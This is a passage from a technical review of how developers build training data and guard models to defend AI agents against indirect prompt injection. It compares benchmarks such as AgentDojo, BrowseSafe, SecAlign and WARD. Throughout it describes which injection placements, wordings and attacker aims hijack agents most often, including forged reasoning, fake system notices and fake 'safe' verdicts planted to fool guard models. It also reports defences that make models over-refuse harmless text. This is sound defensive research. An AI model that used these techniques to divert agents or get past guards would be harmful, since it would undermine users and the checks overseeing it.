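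The reward in reinforcement learning is the user's task score minus the attacker's. An agent that refuses everything fails the user's task, so it cannot earn the maximum reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tune the model on successful runs from clean environments.

They trained two small open models and tested them on their own benchmark and on AgentDojo, an independent test in which agents handle email, banking, travel and team chat. The middle row for each model shows the results after the same two stages of training without injections.

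| Model | Own test: tasks completed | Own test: attack success | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 38.2% | 25.1% | 30.0% | 14.2% |
| Trained without injections | 68.9% | 32.4% | 40.1% | 13.1% |
| Trained with injections | 70.7% | 22.8% | 41.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 67.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 29.2% |
| Trained without injections | 73.9% | 19.3% | 46.5% | 27.1% |
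| Trained with injections | 75.9% | 18.1% | 52.1% | 18.3% |

On the researchers' own test, the success rate of attacks on the larger model fell by half, from 36.1% to 18.1%, but ordinary training without injections accounts for nearly all of that drop. Adding injections lowered the rate by just over one further percentage point, which could easily be noise on 87 tasks. On AgentDojo, adding them lowered it by almost nine points. For the smaller model, ordinary training raised the attack success rate on the researchers' test, perhaps because the model became better at carrying out any instruction. Only training with injections brought the rate below where it started.

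The main weakness of this method is that it can overestimate what an attacker is able to write. *ToolHazard* gives the attacker the same tools as the agent, so a field counts as writable if any tool can change it. In one published example, the injection is in a patient's medical history in a hospital database, which one would expect only staff to edit. To make the placements realistic, a developer would have to add a rule about which tools a stranger can use.

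### Does it matter when and where the agent meets the injection?

ToolHazard also found that attacks succeeded more often in the earliest field the agent read than in the second earliest or a random one. Within a single tool response, the last writable field worked best. Free text was more dangerous than structured formats such as JSON, and Khodayari and colleagues found much the same for pages without markup.

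Guo and colleagues tested position more carefully by using identical wording everywhere and counting only the runs in which the agent had read the injection. They measured the following success rates for injections at the start, middle and end of the carrier:

| Kind of task (model) | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, banking and similar tools (GPT-4o) | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Coding (GPT-5.4) | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
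| Office workflows (GPT-5.4) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |

The end was the best position in all three, though the difference in coding was too small to mean much. The researchers suggest that the model gives more weight to what it reads last before acting.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports almost the opposite, which suggests that the end of a document isn't always the most dangerous place. In its tests, attackers used documents to plant lasting entries in an agent's memory. On one set of documents, attacks on the model Kimi-K2.6 worked 61% of the time when placed shortly after the beginning and 58% in the middle, but only 6% at the very beginning and 3% at the very end. The agent had a defence that marks outside text as untrusted, and the attackers had adapted their wording to it, so the defence may explain why attacks at the very beginning and end rarely worked.

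Studies also disagree on whether it matters when an agent reads an injection. Guo and colleagues tested one office task that uses four applications in all 24 possible reading orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. GPT-5.4 followed 6.8% of the injections it encountered in the first application, 3.5% in the second, 5.4% in the third and 4.9% in the fourth, with overlapping margins of error. Each application appeared equally often in each position, so this design separates timing from location. In *ToolHazard*, the earliest field and a random field usually differ in kind, so part of the apparent timing effect may come from what the fields contain. However, Guo and colleagues could have missed a modest effect because they tested only one task and the injections rarely succeeded.

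The kind of carrier mattered more than reading order. When Guo and colleagues planted an instruction to make a secret list of the machine's files, GPT-5.4 followed it in 86% of runs if it was in the README, 61% in a to-do file, 30% in a data file and 19% in program code. This makes some sense, since people do put instructions for newcomers in README files. But the ranking changes with the model. In tool-based tasks, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries.

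Placement made little difference for some models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed at most 2.6% of the injections in any of the three kinds of task, compared with 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding. The injections used the same stock wording for every model, so the low rates don't show how those three models would respond to injections written specifically for them.

The user's request also matters because it determines where the agent looks. Korgul and colleagues had agents use a copy of LinkedIn to check whether a candidate was allowed to work in the EU. Across three open models, an injection in the candidate's "About" section succeeded in 52% of runs, compared with 29% in the recommendations, 9% in the candidate's own post and 4% in a random post in the feed. When the request told the agent to look in the "About" section, the rate there rose to 59% and the others fell. An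 injection succeeds only if the agent both reads and obeys it, so those in the random post may have failed simply because the agent didn't read them.

### Forged alerts in recorded tasks

When an agent works from screenshots, the developer can alter the one it receives at a chosen step in the task. For *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) searched each recording of an ordinary task for a step at which a conflicting instruction could change the agent's next action. They then replaced the screenshot at that step with one containing a forged alert, such as a fake security check that pops up as the agent is about to pay.

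The benchmark has 1,083 attacked recordings: 200 from the web, 209 from desktop computers, 283 from phones, 200 of documents and 191 of videos. For documents and videos, the researchers put the injection near the end, for example in the last video frame the agent retrieves. They made all the images beforehand, so every model was tested on the same ones.

For the web, desktop and phone tasks, an attack succeeds if the agent's proposed click, which is never carried out, lands on the forged button. Averaged over nine models, attacks succeeded in 43.0% of web tasks, 48.9% of document tasks, 51.2% of phone tasks, 63.7% of desktop tasks and 69.2% of video tasks. An agent can accept the false instruction but miss the button. Claude 4.5 Sonnet hit the button in 42.6% of the desktop tasks, but in 79.0% it either hit the button or lost track of the user's task.

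The agents' original instructions made some of these attacks easier. The desktop agent's instructions, for example, told it to trust on-screen prompts. Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with neutral instructions that also warned against giving alerts priority. The average attack success rate fell only from 55.2% to 50.6%, so the original instructions were not the main reason the models followed the alerts. An explicit instruction to refuse malicious activity reduced the rate to 19.5%.

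This method makes it easy to place an injection where it matters, but it has limits as a source of training data. A recording can't show what happens after the click. Few outside attackers can put a system alert on someone's desktop, although a hostile web page can draw something that looks like one. Every document and video has its injection near the end, so the benchmark provides no evidence on whether other positions would work better or worse.

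### Random, expected or learned placement

A developer can place injections at random, along the agent's expected path, or wherever an attacker model learns to put them.

Random placement takes the least effort and gives the most variety. It suits a guard model that receives the whole page, as in WebAgentGuard. It is wasteful for an agent, which may never open the page containing the hostile review. The run is then counted as a resisted attack even though the agent never saw the injection.

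Some methods place the injection where the agent is likely to encounter it during its task. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent on the user task, records the page elements it encounters, and ranks them by how prominent and exploitable they are. It puts a placeholder in the top-ranked element and runs the agent again to see the context in which the text will appear. A model then writes the injection. If the attack fails, the system tries new wording or another element. The attacker can write only where an ordinary user could, in comments, forms, profiles and messages, or on a site of their own. *MUZZLE* found 44 attacks across four web applications. *Conartist* (2026) includes a version of this method for computer-use agents. It allows at most three places and three attempts per task, and it chooses the places from a fixed list of those an attacker can write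 to.

But agents differ in which pages and files they open. In Guo and colleagues' coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and to-do files in fewer than 5% of its runs, so a training set built around another model's habits could give it almost no injections to learn from. A developer would have to record what the agent being trained opens, and record it again if training changes the agent's habits.

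Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker model to choose both where to place an injection and how to word it. They compared it with a simple method that ranked carriers by past success and always put the injection at the end of the best one available. Moving a stock injection from a random carrier to the top-ranked one raised its success against GPT-4o from 38.8% to 77.1% on new user tasks, and from 25.6% to 34.7% with new attacker goals. The trained attacker did no better than the ranking in most comparisons, and GPT-5.4 did not reliably beat the ranking either when asked to pick the places. Past results seem to be enough for finding weak spots, at least in a small set of known carriers.

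### What a model learns from a fixed position

Always putting injections in the most effective place may teach the model to recognise the place instead of the attack. *SecAlign* (2024) is an early example. Its training data had the injections at the end of the text. Training reduced the share of injections the model followed from 54.7% to 11.0% at the start of a text, and from 64.0% to 6.5% at the end. The improvement was larger at the end, where the training injections had been.

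The model may also learn to reject harmless text in that position. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to resist injections rejected later parts of their input regardless of their content. In the kettle shop, an agent with this habit might ignore the returns panel if the shop moved it below the reviews.

The clean twin from the worked record keeps a guard from flagging every third review, but the guard won't learn to look for injections in the product description if the training data never has any there. The developer also has to vary the carrier and the position. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a later version of SecAlign, puts each injection at a random position for this reason. This and a change to the target answers gave a better balance between security and usefulness.

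A developer can check whether a model has learned only where injections appear by leaving one carrier, such as calendar invitations, out of training and then testing on it. A test whose injections follow the same placement rules as the training data will not reveal this problem. ToolHazard's own benchmark has this flaw because the same procedure was used to choose the fields for training and testing. AgentDojo's injection points were chosen independently, so the lower attack rates there are better evidence that the models learned more than position.

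## How varied are the wording and the aims of the injections?

Developers have to vary the injections' wording and aims as well as their placement. Training data that places injections in reviews, emails and footers may still word them all in a similar way. If they are all forceful commands, the agent may learn to ignore forceful commands but still obey a polite note about updated delivery details.

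### Styles of wording

| Wording | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Open command | Tells the agent directly what to do, often with an order to drop its earlier instructions |
| Claimed authority | Poses in ordinary prose as the user, a manager or support staff |
| Urgency | Sets a deadline or threatens a loss |
| Fake system or security notice | Copies the format of messages the agent trusts, such as system messages or results from its own tools |
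| Task-relevant suggestion | Presents the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task |
| Text that blends with the page | Avoids commands and imitates the site's own tone |
| Another language | Gives the instruction in a language the page doesn't otherwise use |

Many injections combine several of these. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sorted wording into six classes by which part of the text the attacker changes to make a model comply, leaving out the goal and the carrier. Even similar claims can fall into different classes. For example, a claim to be the administrator is social pressure if written as a sentence but forgery if formatted as a system message. Marking outside text to distinguish it from trusted messages addresses the forgery, but social pressure requires a model that resists persuasion or a separate check on who is speaking.

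They used the scheme to compare injections from thirteen public benchmarks with emails from the *LLMail-Inject* contest (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). In the contest, 839 participants tried to hijack a simulated email assistant whose defences they knew about, and submitted 208,095 distinct texts. The table shows the share of texts in each class, and one text can belong to several.

| Class | Benchmarks | Contest emails |
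|---|---|---|
| Command or reworked instruction | 99% | 99% |
| Imitation of a trusted format | 35% | 76% |
| Disguised text, including other languages | 5% | 69% |
| Reasons to comply, such as authority or urgency | 29% | 67% |
| Invented situation, such as a role or a game | 14% | 4% |
| Limits on the form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

Contest entrants, who faced a working defence, disguised their text far more often than benchmark makers do, so a training set modelled on the benchmarks would contain very little disguised text. This doesn't show that disguise works best, since only about 2% of the distinct contest emails achieved their goal.

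### What the attacker wants

The aims fall into four groups, which the kettle shop can illustrate:

- Data theft: the agent sends the customer's address to an outsider.
- Unauthorized action: the agent changes the delivery address or buys something.
- Manipulated answer: the agent reports the wrong return period, or recommends a kettle because a review told it to.
- Obstruction: the agent gives up, or wanders around the site without finishing.

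Unauthorized actions are a common aim of injections in generated environments, probably because they are the easiest to score. Obstruction is harder to score, because agents also fail without an attack. Korgul and colleagues found that 639 of their 3,780 attacked runs reached the 35-step limit after the agent had encountered the injection, which they interpret as agents going in circles. Some of those runs would probably have failed anyway, since one of the six models completed only 22% of the tasks on clean pages.

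### Which wordings work on agents?

Korgul and colleagues built every injection from one of seven principles of persuasion and one of five techniques for manipulating language models. They tried all 35 pairings on 18 tasks with six models, so each technique appeared in 756 runs. Dividing their counts of successful attacks by 756 gives a success rate of 14.6% for orders to ignore earlier instructions, and about 30% each for forged reasoning, repeated examples and a fixed string of added text. Among the principles, claims that others had already complied worked most often (31.9%) and appeals to a shared identity worked least often (18.3%).

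Slight tailoring made a larger difference. When the researchers changed at most a fifth of the text to mention what the user had asked for, attack success rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. All six models became more vulnerable on the calendar task, but only three did on the food-delivery task.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in which 464 participants were free to choose their own attacks. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, participants had to get the agent to carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply. The organizers used language models to label the strategies, then cut the list to 27 by hand.

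Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Telling the agent to switch off its critical or safety-related thinking succeeded 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening punishment 4.0%. The average for all attempts was 3.2%, so no strategy was far ahead. The leading strategies also differed between tool use, coding and computer use, which is a reason not to train on only the few most successful. Forged reasoning may have ranked first because most of the models ran with their own reasoning switched off. Participants also tended to reuse a favourite strategy, so a strategy's success rate partly reflects the skill of the people who chose it.

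One participant's template, which presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel, produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Damianakis and Psounis would class it as an invented situation, and they found no example of that class in four widely used agent benchmarks. A developer should remove near copies before training on successful attacks, so that a template like this one isn't counted 63 times.

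### How BrowseSafe varies its attacks

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), from Perplexity and Purdue University, is the most systematic attempt to vary injections on synthetic web pages. Its dataset has 14,719 pages, 11,039 for training and 3,680 for testing. BrowseSafe++, a collection of live injections, came later.

The researchers studied 100,000 anonymized outputs from a browser agent in daily use to learn how pages are laid out and how they differ. They then took text from real websites, anonymized it and wrapped it in generated HTML in one of eight styles. They added harmless distractors, such as HTML comments and hidden form fields that hold security codes, to both clean and attacked pages. These distractors resemble the places where attackers hide text. Finally, they planted an injection in about half the pages.

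The injections belong to eleven types in three groups:

- The five basic types are a message marked as important, a to-do item, a labelled instruction, an order to ignore earlier instructions, and an instruction inside a web address.
- The four advanced types redefine the agent's role, ask for its system instructions, fake the end of the page's content, or apply pressure in the name of an authority.
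- The two sophisticated types ask a hypothetical question or use another language.

Five placements are hidden: HTML comments, data attributes, text that the page's styling hides, hidden form fields, and labels for images and controls. For the visible placements, a language model rewrites an existing paragraph, list item, footer, table cell or block quote so that the injection fits its surroundings. The paper lists nine placements in one passage and ten in another, and its test results include no block quotes. The injections are also worded in one of three styles. Explicit injections give open commands, indirect ones sound like standard procedure, and stealth ones avoid any word that would give them away.

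The researchers ran more than 20 detectors on the test pages. The table below gives their average balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of attacked pages they caught and the share of clean pages they passed.

| Feature | Easiest to detect | Hardest to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Attack type | Request for system instructions, 85.0% | Another language, 76.0% |
| Placement | Data attribute or hidden form field, 91.6% | Rewritten paragraph, about 75% |
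| Style | Explicit, 84.6% | Stealth, 75.3% |
| Distractors | None, 90.5% | Ten, 79.6% |

The table leaves out footers and table cells, which scored even lower but appeared on only 17 pages. Every attack type except the use of other languages scored between 80% and 85%, so placement and style affected detection more than type did. Three distractors lowered accuracy by nine points compared with none, though only 44 test pages had no distractors. Adding more than three made little difference. The researchers also found that detectors trained without distractors simply memorized the vocabulary of the attacks.

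The injections are less evenly spread across the categories than the list suggests. Of the 1,835 attacked test pages, 1,109 use the explicit style, because indirect and stealth texts had to pass stricter quality filters and offered less variety. On 876 pages, the chosen placement didn't suit the page, so the software rewrote a paragraph instead. Only 26 injections ended up in a footer, list or table. The aims vary least. The researchers say nearly all the attacks try to steal data or do something similar, so a guard trained on these pages gets almost no examples of other aims, such as stating a false return period.

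The researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the training pages. It caught 84.1% of the attacked test pages, and 97.8% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.904. The best untrained model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863. The researchers then left some kinds of page out of training and tested the detector on them:

| Left out of training | F1 score |
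|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.905 |
| Some websites | 0.935 |
| Some attack types | 0.863 |
| Some placements | 0.788 |

The experiments did not leave any of the three styles out of training, so the results don't show whether a detector trained on open commands would recognize stealthy ones. The detector scored four points lower on new attack types, which is encouraging, but those types probably shared styles and an aim with the ones it had seen. Training on a style of wording also doesn't guarantee that a detector will recognize it reliably. The detector had seen injections in other languages during training but reached only 82% balanced accuracy on them, against 89% to 96% on the other ten types.

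### Injections that contain no instruction

Some attacks contain no explicit instruction. For example, a form field for the customer's phone number can collect it without addressing the agent. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 991 pieces of hostile web text from five earlier attacks. Two people checked each piece and found an explicit instruction in 601 of them. The other 390 were captions that a model had written for tampered images (204) and page elements designed to collect private information (186).

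None of the five text detectors caught any of those 186 page elements, and the best of them caught 8% of the captions without instructions. Among similar texts that did contain instructions, GPT-4o caught 92% of the page elements and 40% of the captions. Every pop-up text also contained an explicit instruction, but other text obscured it, so the five detectors together caught only about 1% of the pop-up texts.

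The two groups of texts may differ in other ways, so a second experiment gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues rewrote the hostile comments from WASP by hand, keeping the attacker's intent but removing the explicit instruction. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. The set has only 84 comments. The experiment also measured only detection, so the rewritten comments may have been less effective at hijacking an agent as well.

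These detectors judged each piece of text by itself. A request for a phone number is normal at a checkout but odd on a page about return periods, so judging it requires knowing the page and the user's task. More rewordings of overt commands won't teach a model to make that judgment. Each training record has to include the user's request, as the records for Cao and colleagues' guard do.

### Counting the combinations

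The injections in Cao and colleagues' training data have six kinds of aim and 14 carriers, eight laid over the page and six within its content. If a developer also wanted three levels of visibility and five wordings, there would be 6 × 14 × 3 × 5 = 1,260 combinations.

Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of one feature appears at least once with every value of each other feature. Each page has one carrier and one aim, so covering all 14 × 6 = 84 pairs takes at least 84 pages, and 84 are also enough to cover the pairs involving wording and visibility. The developer can number the carriers from 0 to 13 and the aims from 0 to 5, make one page for each pair, and add the two numbers. The remainder after dividing the sum by 5 selects the wording, and the remainder after dividing it by 3 selects the visibility.

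Those 84 pages cover one fifteenth of the 1,260 combinations, and only 84 of the 420 ways to combine a carrier, an aim and a wording. The missing combinations matter because an agent might resist urgent reviews, and resist data theft in emails, yet fall for an urgent email that asks for data. Korgul and colleagues found that orders to ignore earlier instructions were the weakest technique overall, but that pairing them with friendliness was among the most successful combinations against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

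The arithmetic also covers only the features somebody thought to list. On one email task, Korgul and colleagues compared 35 pairs of injections that asked the agent to click either a button or a link. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked the button in 66% of runs and the link in 9%. If a grid left out that feature, all of its injections could use links.

A large dataset can fail even the pairwise test. BrowseSafe's test set has 1,835 attacked pages, but only two have the injection in a table cell, so those pages can cover at most two of its eleven attack types. One page for each pair is useful for finding gaps but gives a model very little to learn from.

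### Many paraphrases, few strategies

The easiest way to produce more injections is to have a language model reword each one many times. For *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of injection detectors, GPT-4o-mini wrote three paraphrases of each real example of the two scarcest attack types. The researchers warn that the results are more uniform in vocabulary than attacks from outside sources. Paraphrases keep the original strategy by design, and those written by a single model share its typical phrasing. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that rewording an attack produces others with the same strategy but rarely leads to a new strategy.

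Asking a model to write injections from general strategies may work better than asking it to paraphrase existing ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract twelve families of techniques from successful contest emails and use them to write 500 new injections. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. The techniques can evidently be reused, but the experiment had no matching set of 500 paraphrases, so it is unclear whether they work better than paraphrasing.

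Studies measure variety in several ways:

| Measure | What it calculates | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Overlap in word sequences between injections | An old strategy in new words looks varied |
| Embedding distance | Average distance between texts that a model has turned into vectors | Differences in topic look like differences in strategy |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different texts | Depends on the same vectors |
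| Class coverage | Number of categories present | Ignores variety within a category |

The Vendi score measures variety as exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between all n texts, divided by n. If 100 injections consist of 20 copies each of five unrelated texts, the score is 5. It is 100 only if all 100 injections are completely dissimilar. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for judging synthetic agent data, also measures variety in features that the user names, because a Vendi score is hard to interpret.

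*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that attacks with varied embeddings may still be similar in style. Damianakis and Psounis found strong evidence of this when they grouped benchmark injections by their embeddings. The groups reflected each benchmark's phrasing more than the attack strategy. Pairs from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs.

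Sample size and subject matter can also distort the scores. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks, therefore replaces goals, names and addresses with placeholders before comparing equal numbers of injections. Without the placeholders, a set that repeated one request with 100 different email addresses could look diverse.

It is much less clear how far variety improves a defence. Meta-SecAlign followed fewer than 5% of the injections in two template-based benchmarks but 32% of those from the LLMail-Inject contest, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues. The contest injections were more varied, but contestants had also refined them against live defences. In *PISmith* (2026), broader training data raised an attacker model's single-attempt success against a smaller version of Meta-SecAlign from 87% to 99%. However, there was also more of this data, and it was used to train the attacker,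 not the defence.

None of these studies trained two defenders on the same number of injections with different degrees of variety. A developer could make this comparison by training one defender on 1,000 paraphrases of ten injections and another on 1,000 injections that different people wrote independently, then testing both on strategies that appear in neither set.

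## What is the model taught to answer on each page?

However varied the injections are, a model can learn from them only if each page comes with an answer or a score. Developers use five main kinds, shown here for the attacked page in the kettle shop:

| What the model learns from | For the attacked kettle page | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict | "Injection present" | Does not indicate which text was to blame |
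| A verdict with reasons | The same verdict, where the injection appears, what the attacker wants and a short explanation | Somebody has to write the explanations |
| A preferred and a rejected response | "30 days" is better than a response that changes the address | Rules out only the mistake in the pair |
| The unchanged correct action | Whatever the agent would do next on the clean page | The agent never mentions the attack |
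| A reward | A high score for answering "30 days" and leaving the address alone | For an agent, needs a site that works |

Verdicts are for guard models, and preferred responses and correct actions are for agents. Rewards can train either.

### Verdicts, with and without reasons

A verdict can be a single word, "yes" or "no". In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers asked general-purpose models that they had not fine-tuned whether a prompt contained an injection, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They concluded that a detector needs fine-tuning on this narrow task to raise few false alarms.

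A bare verdict also doesn't tell the agent's software which text to remove. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 60 long tasks involving shopping, code repositories and everyday errands. With Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2, an agent using GPT-4o completed 60.0% of tasks on clean data but only 20.8% under attack. Without the detector, it completed 55.5% under attack. When the detector found an injection, the software discarded everything the tool had returned, including the facts the task needed.

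Cao and colleagues train the guard model WARD to write its reasoning first, then the attacker's aim, the location of the injection and the verdict. The location is given only as HTML, screenshot, both or none, so the software could not use it to identify which review to remove from a kettle's product page.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reasoning for the training examples. It had to work out the known verdict and location from the page, and received a hint if it got either wrong. This should produce better explanations than asking a model to justify a given label, but with only two possible verdicts, learning that its first verdict was wrong reveals the correct one. The published tests of WARD do not include a version trained on verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much the explanations help.

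### A preferred response and a rejected one

*SecAlign* showed in 2024 how to make preference pairs without human labelling. It started from a public collection of instructions and answers, in which many instructions come with data to work on. It added the instruction from a randomly chosen example to the end of another example's data. The preferred response was the answer to the original instruction, and the rejected response was the answer to the added one, which the collection already contained. In the paper's illustration, the real task is to write code that checks for prime numbers and the added text is a question about dinosaurs, so the model learns to prefer the code to an answer about dinosaurs.

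Ninety percent of the pairs were built this way. The other 10% had a fake answer to the real task before the added instruction, so that the task appeared to be finished.

An earlier method, StruQ, trained only on the preferred response by minimizing −log p(y₊ | x), where x is the attacked input and y₊ the preferred response. SecAlign also uses the rejected response, y₋, and minimizes

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

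Here π is the probability the model currently gives a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Comparing both probabilities with their starting values keeps the model from drifting too far from what it could already do.

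The second response matters because a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^L possible responses of length L, so training can make the right answer more likely without making the attacker's much less likely. In a classifier with only two classes, making one more likely always makes the other less likely. In one test, the average log probability of the rejected responses fell to about −140 with StruQ and about −300 with SecAlign, which did not make the preferred responses less likely.

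The strongest attacks, which a program had optimized against the model, worked on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 97% of cases. The rate was 45% after training with StruQ and 8% after training with SecAlign. But the goal of these attacks was only to make the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase, and the test used 208 short text exercises that didn't require an agent to finish a task.

The later *Meta-SecAlign* did include agents. Its training reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, while task completion fell by only two points, to 87.6%. The method appears less effective on the longer tasks in AgentDyn. Li and colleagues found that attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo but 9.0% on AgentDyn, not far below the 11.9% for the Llama model it came from. However, the Llama figure overstates that model's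 resistance to attack, because it completed only 6% of the AgentDyn tasks under attack, against 53% for Meta-SecAlign, and a model that can barely use its tools will also fail at many of the attacker's tasks.

### How a model learns the wrong lesson

Suppose a developer makes 2,000 copies of the kettle page and adds a malicious sentence to the third review on 1,000 of them. A detector that flags every page with an added sentence classifies all 2,000 correctly, even though it has learned nothing about the request in that sentence. It could recognize the added sentence by its length, its tone or how it connects to the rest of the review.

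Now suppose the developer adds a harmless sentence to each of the other 1,000 pages. The same detector flags all 2,000 pages, so its accuracy drops to 50%. To do better, the model has to learn some other difference between the two groups.

Adding harmless text to only some of the clean pages leaves much of the problem in place. If half of all pages are malicious and a share h of the clean ones contain added text, a detector that flags every insertion has an accuracy of 1 − h/2. When half of the clean pages contain added text, its accuracy is still 75%.

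Researchers call this shortcut learning, and defences against injection show several forms of it. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that many detectors react to certain words, so they may flag a programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* found that adding single words common in attacks, such as "override", to harmless requests raised false refusals by up to 50%, while technical terms of similar length had no such effect.

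The same researchers put two harmless questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU into one prompt. Llama 3 refused to answer the second question 4% of the time before defensive training, 90% after StruQ and 34% after SecAlign. It rarely refused the first question in any version. Both methods put their training injections at the end of the text.

A detector may also depend on the general form of its training examples. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, collected harmless tool outputs from two agent benchmarks by repeating the correct tool calls with no attacker present. Fifteen detectors had false-alarm rates on these outputs ranging from zero to more than 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change, and would have stopped about 60% of the AgentDojo tasks with no attack under way.

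PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA, a benchmark of attacked emails, tables and code. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 95.1% of new injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, but only as short, standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in the product names of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of those it had not. Training on the attack text evidently didn't help when the surroundings were different. The best detector on both agent benchmarks had trained on inputs like those that agents read, although it was also newer than most of the others.

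Changing a detector's threshold is unlikely to fix a shortcut. For the detectors trained for *PIDS-Bench*, no threshold gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of difficult harmless texts. A developer has to add harmless look-alikes to the training data instead.

However, one kind of look-alike is not enough. InjecGuard was designed not to react to keywords, and Liu found that it gives exactly the same scores as PIGuard. A detector can thus learn to ignore harmless keywords and still flag a password confirmation, which contains no instruction. For a browser agent, the look-alikes should include ordinary confirmations, the site's own directions, articles about prompt injection, and harmless text in every place where the attacks appear.

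### WARD: a guard trained on matched insertions

Cao and colleagues built harmless insertions into WARD's training data from the start. For the part based on real websites, they took up to 50 of the most visited sites in each of 21 categories and removed unusable addresses, leaving 808. They generated five user tasks for each address and had an agent carry them out, saving the HTML and a screenshot at every step. For the other part, they ran 20 tasks on each of their 20 coded platforms. They used 709 addresses and ten platforms for the main training set. They kept 49 addresses and four platforms for a later stage, and the rest for testing.

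The added text is overlaid on the real pages, and on the coded platforms it appears where people normally write. A model writes two versions of the text for the same page, user task and carrier, but receives an attacker's goal for only one of them. Each malicious text goes into the HTML, the screenshot or both.

The resulting dataset has 177,585 examples, 86,783 malicious and 90,802 benign. The paper also mentions benign examples that are identical to the original page but doesn't say how many there are. The share h in the formula above may therefore be somewhat below 1.

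#### Attacks on the guard itself

An attacker can also plant text aimed at the guard, such as a claim that the page has passed a security check. The first round of training did not prepare WARD for this. When the researchers added fake verdicts to the malicious pages in five tests, the smaller version of WARD caught between 62% and 89% of those pages on average, depending on where the fake verdict appeared.

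They therefore took 10,500 malicious training examples and added one of nine stock statements to each, saying that the page was safe. After training on these and 10,500 benign examples, the guard caught every attack in the same tests, where the fake verdicts had a different format. But this stage brings back the insertion shortcut. The benign examples had no such statements, so any text about the verdict always indicated an attack. That rule is mostly reasonable, since few benign pages contain text meant to influence a guard's verdict, but the guard might also flag a shop's security badge or an article about guard models. The tests could not have revealed this because they added fake verdicts only to malicious pages.

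#### The attacker loop

In the last stage, an attacker model tries to get past the guard. For each page, it receives a channel, an aim and a record of earlier attempts, including the guard's reasoning and the attempts that worked elsewhere on the same site. A validator rejects attempts that miss the aim, do not appear on the page or seem too weak to divert an agent. Gemini 3 Flash serves as both attacker and validator. The attacker gets up to five tries per page and stops after ten successes on a site.

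The attacks that get through become training data, along with benign pages from the same sites. The guard now learns by reinforcement:

| Guard's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict and right location | 1 |
| Right verdict, wrong location | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |

This stage ran for three rounds, each with new attacks on the updated guard. An attacker with ten tries per page could get past the smaller guard on 28.8% of test pages before this stage and on 5.6% afterwards. The attacker was the same model in training and testing. The validator only estimates whether an agent would follow the text, so some of the attacks that fooled the guard might never have worked on an agent.

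#### Results and false alarms

The finished guard models are small, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. The table compares the share of attacked pages caught by the smaller one and by three other models.

| Test | WARD 0.8B | WebAgentGuard 8B | BrowseSafe detector | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD's own test set | 99.6% | 85.2% | 19.4% | 96.5% |
| Pop-ups on popular sites | 100% | 76.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
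| EIA | 100% | 84.7% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| VPI-Bench | 100% | 78.1% | 0% | 93.1% |
| WASP | 100% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

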